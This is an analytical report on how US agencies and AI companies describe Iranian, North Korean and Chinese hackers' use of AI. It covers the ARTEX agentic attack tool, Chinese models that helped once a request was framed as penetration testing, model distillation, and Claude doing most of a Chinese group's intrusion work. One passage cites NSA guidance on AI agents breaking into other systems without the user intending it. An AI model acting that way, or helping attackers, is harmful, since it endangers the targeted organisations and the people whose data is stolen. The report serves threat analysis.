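In September 2026, several officials spoke about AI at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. CyberScoop reported that Bilnoski said AI was "taking actors to the next level" and that its use was growing exponentially, "whether it's nation-state or criminal". The next day, the FBI released a new cyber strategy, in which it wrote that AI-enabled tools were "compressing intrusion timelines and lowering barriers to entry for less sophisticated actors", without naming a country. Leatherman announced the strategy and singled out hackers working for Beijing as a "significant risk",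 according to *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals* (Combs, 2026).

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy, said that the United States and its allies were "buying time" to secure their systems. He wanted to keep advanced AI out of adversaries' hands and warned that "once you fall behind, it is much more difficult to make it up" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

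Cairncross was talking about America's position and didn't apply either idea to particular countries in those remarks, but the two ideas have different implications for Iran. If falling behind is hard to reverse, Iran should find it hard to catch up with China. But if the United States is only buying time, adversaries will presumably get the technology eventually, and Iran might have it too.

White House policy may partly explain why officials so rarely named Iran or North Korea that year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted that President Trump's 2026 cyber strategy mentions none of the four states and discusses only cybercrime in any detail. Officials who follow that strategy have little reason to compare Iran with China in public, whatever they believe about AI.

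## Agency warnings, guidance and reported cases

US agencies' technical warnings from late 2026 are blunter about AI than the speeches were. In November the FBI wrote that a free hacking tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. But the agencies don't blame any country in their summaries of these attacks. AI companies reported most of the public cases that do involve Iran and North Korea. In most of those cases AI saved the hackers time, and the main exception is North Korea's IT workers.

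### NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in a speech on September 28, 2023. Most of the center's public work is about protecting American AI systems from foreigners rather than studying how foreign hackers use AI.

Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", according to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center*. He wanted the center to turn foreign intelligence into best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security systems and the companies that supply the military. He also expected adversaries to look for flaws in US and allied AI systems. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) quotes his warning that they would try to "co-opt our advances in AI". An earlier NSA study identified theft and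 sabotage of AI models as a major security challenge, according to a news report reproduced in the blog post *NSA AI Security Center*.

Nakasone said adversaries were "moving quickly to develop and apply" their own AI. He does not name Iran or North Korea in either account of the speech.

His successor, General Timothy Haugh, described the center similarly at the Billington summit in September 2024. He said it added value by protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly. Clark reports in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* that Haugh also said NSA helps the government understand the risk of AI in adversaries' hands. He was describing NSA's job and reported no findings.

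The guidance NSA has published with its partners fits this pattern. NSA lists guidelines on building secure AI systems (November 2023), protecting training data (May 2025) and using AI in industrial equipment (December 2025). In April 2026 it joined Australia's cyber agency and others in advising organizations on adopting AI agents. In October NSA (2026) announced guidance on what to do when an AI agent takes significant actions its user didn't intend, such as breaking into another system during a test with no foreign hacker involved.

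By then NSA had renamed the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that federal agencies have started to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order from President Trump directs them to. On the center's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA writes that adversaries are "highly capable of using and exploiting" the technology to do harm. It gives this as a reason for having the center but doesn't say which adversaries it means.

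The AI Security Center's future is unclear. In September 2026 NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that nobody had decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center. China is the only country with its own mission center, which shows that it is a priority for NSA, though it would probably have one even without Chinese hacking.

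NSA may also know much more than it publishes. In August 2026 it was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing of AI models, and a top official wanted access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such tests could show whether a model helps a mediocre hacker more than an expert, which would be better evidence about Iran than anything in the center's guidance.

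### Homeland Security and a smaller CISA

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, wrote about hackers' use of AI earlier than most. In its *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024*, published in September 2023, it warned that hackers had begun testing malware developed with AI and that AI could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. It singled out China among the governments developing AI that could support such attacks.

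In the next edition, from October 2024, the department expected generative AI to "incrementally" improve hackers' malware, scanning tools and deceptive messages. This forecast was about hackers in general.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the administration proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs. At the time, CISA hadn't replaced its chief AI officer. Other agencies had early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried officials, but CISA didn't.

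Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how the threat is changing, but now lacks "the bench strength". Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, argued that the agency should be helping to write the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. An industry source said companies were no longer sure whom to share threat intelligence with.

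The industry source's complaint probably matters most for judging foreign hackers, because CISA has fewer cases to compare if victims stop calling. Some experts doubted that CISA was very effective before the cuts. Its acting director has since told staff that he plans to hire more than 300 people.

### "Not years, it is months"

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint appeal to business leaders. These countries share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". David Imbordino, NSA's cybersecurity director, and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, signed for the United States.

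NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), signed by senior NSA and CISA officials, says that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and increases the speed and complexity of attacks.

They also wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The sentence before it is about frontier models, the most capable ones, which the agencies predicted would outpace the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. The timeline is therefore not a forecast that weaker hackers will soon catch up. The agencies gave no probabilities and cited no cases.

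The statement names no country, but we can infer little from that about what the signatories believe. They were asking executives to patch faster, replace old systems and rehearse for a breach, which a hospital should do whether its attackers work for China, Iran or no government.

Lower barriers to hacking matter less to Iran's and North Korea's established hackers than to newcomers, but either government could benefit if it can now train recruits faster or use people it would once have turned away.

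### The ARTEX warnings

In November the FBI described ARTEX, a tool that fits the Five Eyes warning fairly well. ARTEX is free software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the steps. A developer released it in July 2026, and criminals were misusing it by August.

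The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

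The FBI wrote that ARTEX speeds up attacks and lowers the barrier to entry, and that small groups could now run several campaigns at once, on a scale "previously unavailable to them". CISA was more restrained, writing in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 30, 2026) that ARTEX and similar tools "do not change" attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, but let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

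Both agencies can be right. ARTEX gives beginners techniques that are new to them but familiar to network defenders. It would mostly save time for a trained Iranian hacker, who presumably knows many of those techniques already.

ARTEX also seems badly suited to China's specialty, which is gaining footholds in American infrastructure in advance. Those footholds are useful only while nobody notices them, and the FBI noted that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous network traffic and that attackers succeed because they finish before defenders can respond. Iran has done best against poorly defended targets. Since ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, Iran could use it to break into more of them without getting any better at keeping hidden footholds.

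The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a similar example in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. AI greatly extended the attacker's reach, but the attack still relied on devices with weak passwords and no second login check.

The FBI's description of the models behind ARTEX is a better argument that the gap is narrowing. The tool has no model of its own, so users connect one. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers examined, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that had no visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. An Iranian hacker can therefore use much the same tool and models as a Chinese hacker.

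American AI may be spreading by the same route. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were training models on the outputs of leading US models to copy their abilities, a technique called distillation. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies calling the effort "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The warning is about China catching up with the United States in AI (see also *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, Townsend, 2026). But if Chinese companies then release their models for anyone to download, Iran and North Korea get those abilities too.

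China would still have more hackers to put the models to work, and perhaps private tools that are better than ARTEX.

### Whom the FBI blamed in December

On December 5, 2026, the FBI followed up with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*. The FBI wrote that since at least October, hackers had used AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. It called ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks".

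The FBI blamed only "malicious cyber actors". Skinner confirms that the FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests. In November, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) had described the tool's users as criminals and nation-states, without naming the nations.

The FBI may not know who the hackers are. Investigators often recognize a group by its tools and habits, and thousands of people now have the same tool. Much of the technical advice in the notice helps companies tell ARTEX from other AI tools, which doesn't show whether the hackers are Iranian or Russian. CISA had reported "numerous" AI-assisted incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’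 AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

### North Korea's IT workers

US agencies have been much more specific about North Korea's IT-worker scheme. In January 2025 the FBI warned that the workers were using AI and face-swapping software in video interviews to hide their identities. It also warned that some had stolen their employers' data and demanded ransom for it, so the scheme is a hacking threat as well as a fraud.

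North Korea's IT worker scheme was already doing well without generative AI. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that the country had sent thousands of IT workers abroad and that some earned more than $300,000 a year.

Anthropic made a stronger claim in its August 2025 threat report, concluding that AI had removed the training bottleneck that once limited how many of these workers North Korea could send. Their training used to take years. Anthropic found workers who apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without its Claude model, but who were still passing technical interviews and keeping their jobs.

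This case is probably the best public evidence that AI has given one of the weaker states, North Korea, programming skill it lacked. China has plenty of programmers, so it would gain less from the same help. But Anthropic could see only the workers who used Claude, not how many people North Korea had trained or placed. Showing that the bottleneck had gone would require counting placements before and after AI. Holding a programming job with Claude's help is also much less demanding than breaking into a well-defended network.

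North Korea's more conventional hackers seem to have used AI mainly to save time. Google reported in February 2026 that one group had used its Gemini model to research defense and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. Such research helps hackers prepare fake job offers, but they could also do it more slowly with a search engine.

### Iran

The clearest US advisory on Iranian hackers and AI is mainly about propaganda. In October 2024 the FBI, the Treasury and Israel's cyber agency described an Iranian group that broke into computer systems and used commercial AI services to alter voices and make images for the messages it published afterwards. In June 2025 US agencies warned that Iran might retaliate for attacks on its territory. They cautioned companies about unpatched software and default passwords, and didn't mention AI.

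The AI companies have reported more. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named state hackers among their users for the first time, including an Iranian group that was getting help with code and phishing emails. That October, OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control devices. The group had broken into equipment at American water utilities in 2023, largely by using default passwords. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT gave the group no new capability.

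In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state hackers it tracked. Like Microsoft's findings, this shows that state hackers use AI, but not that the gap between them is narrowing. Iranian hackers may use Gemini most because they need the most help, and their heavy use doesn't show whether their attacks improved more than China's.

One Iranian case suggests a new ability. In November 2025 Google reported that the group known as MuddyWater had used Gemini to help develop its own malware, which Google considered a step up for the group. While asking Gemini for help, the hackers pasted in code that revealed the address of their control server, and Google used this mistake to disrupt them.

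That same month Anthropic reported a much more ambitious operation by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude had done an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. If the reported cases were a fair sample, they would suggest that China was gaining at least as much from AI as Iran was. But none of these companies could see a Chinese or Iranian unit running DeepSeek on its own machines.
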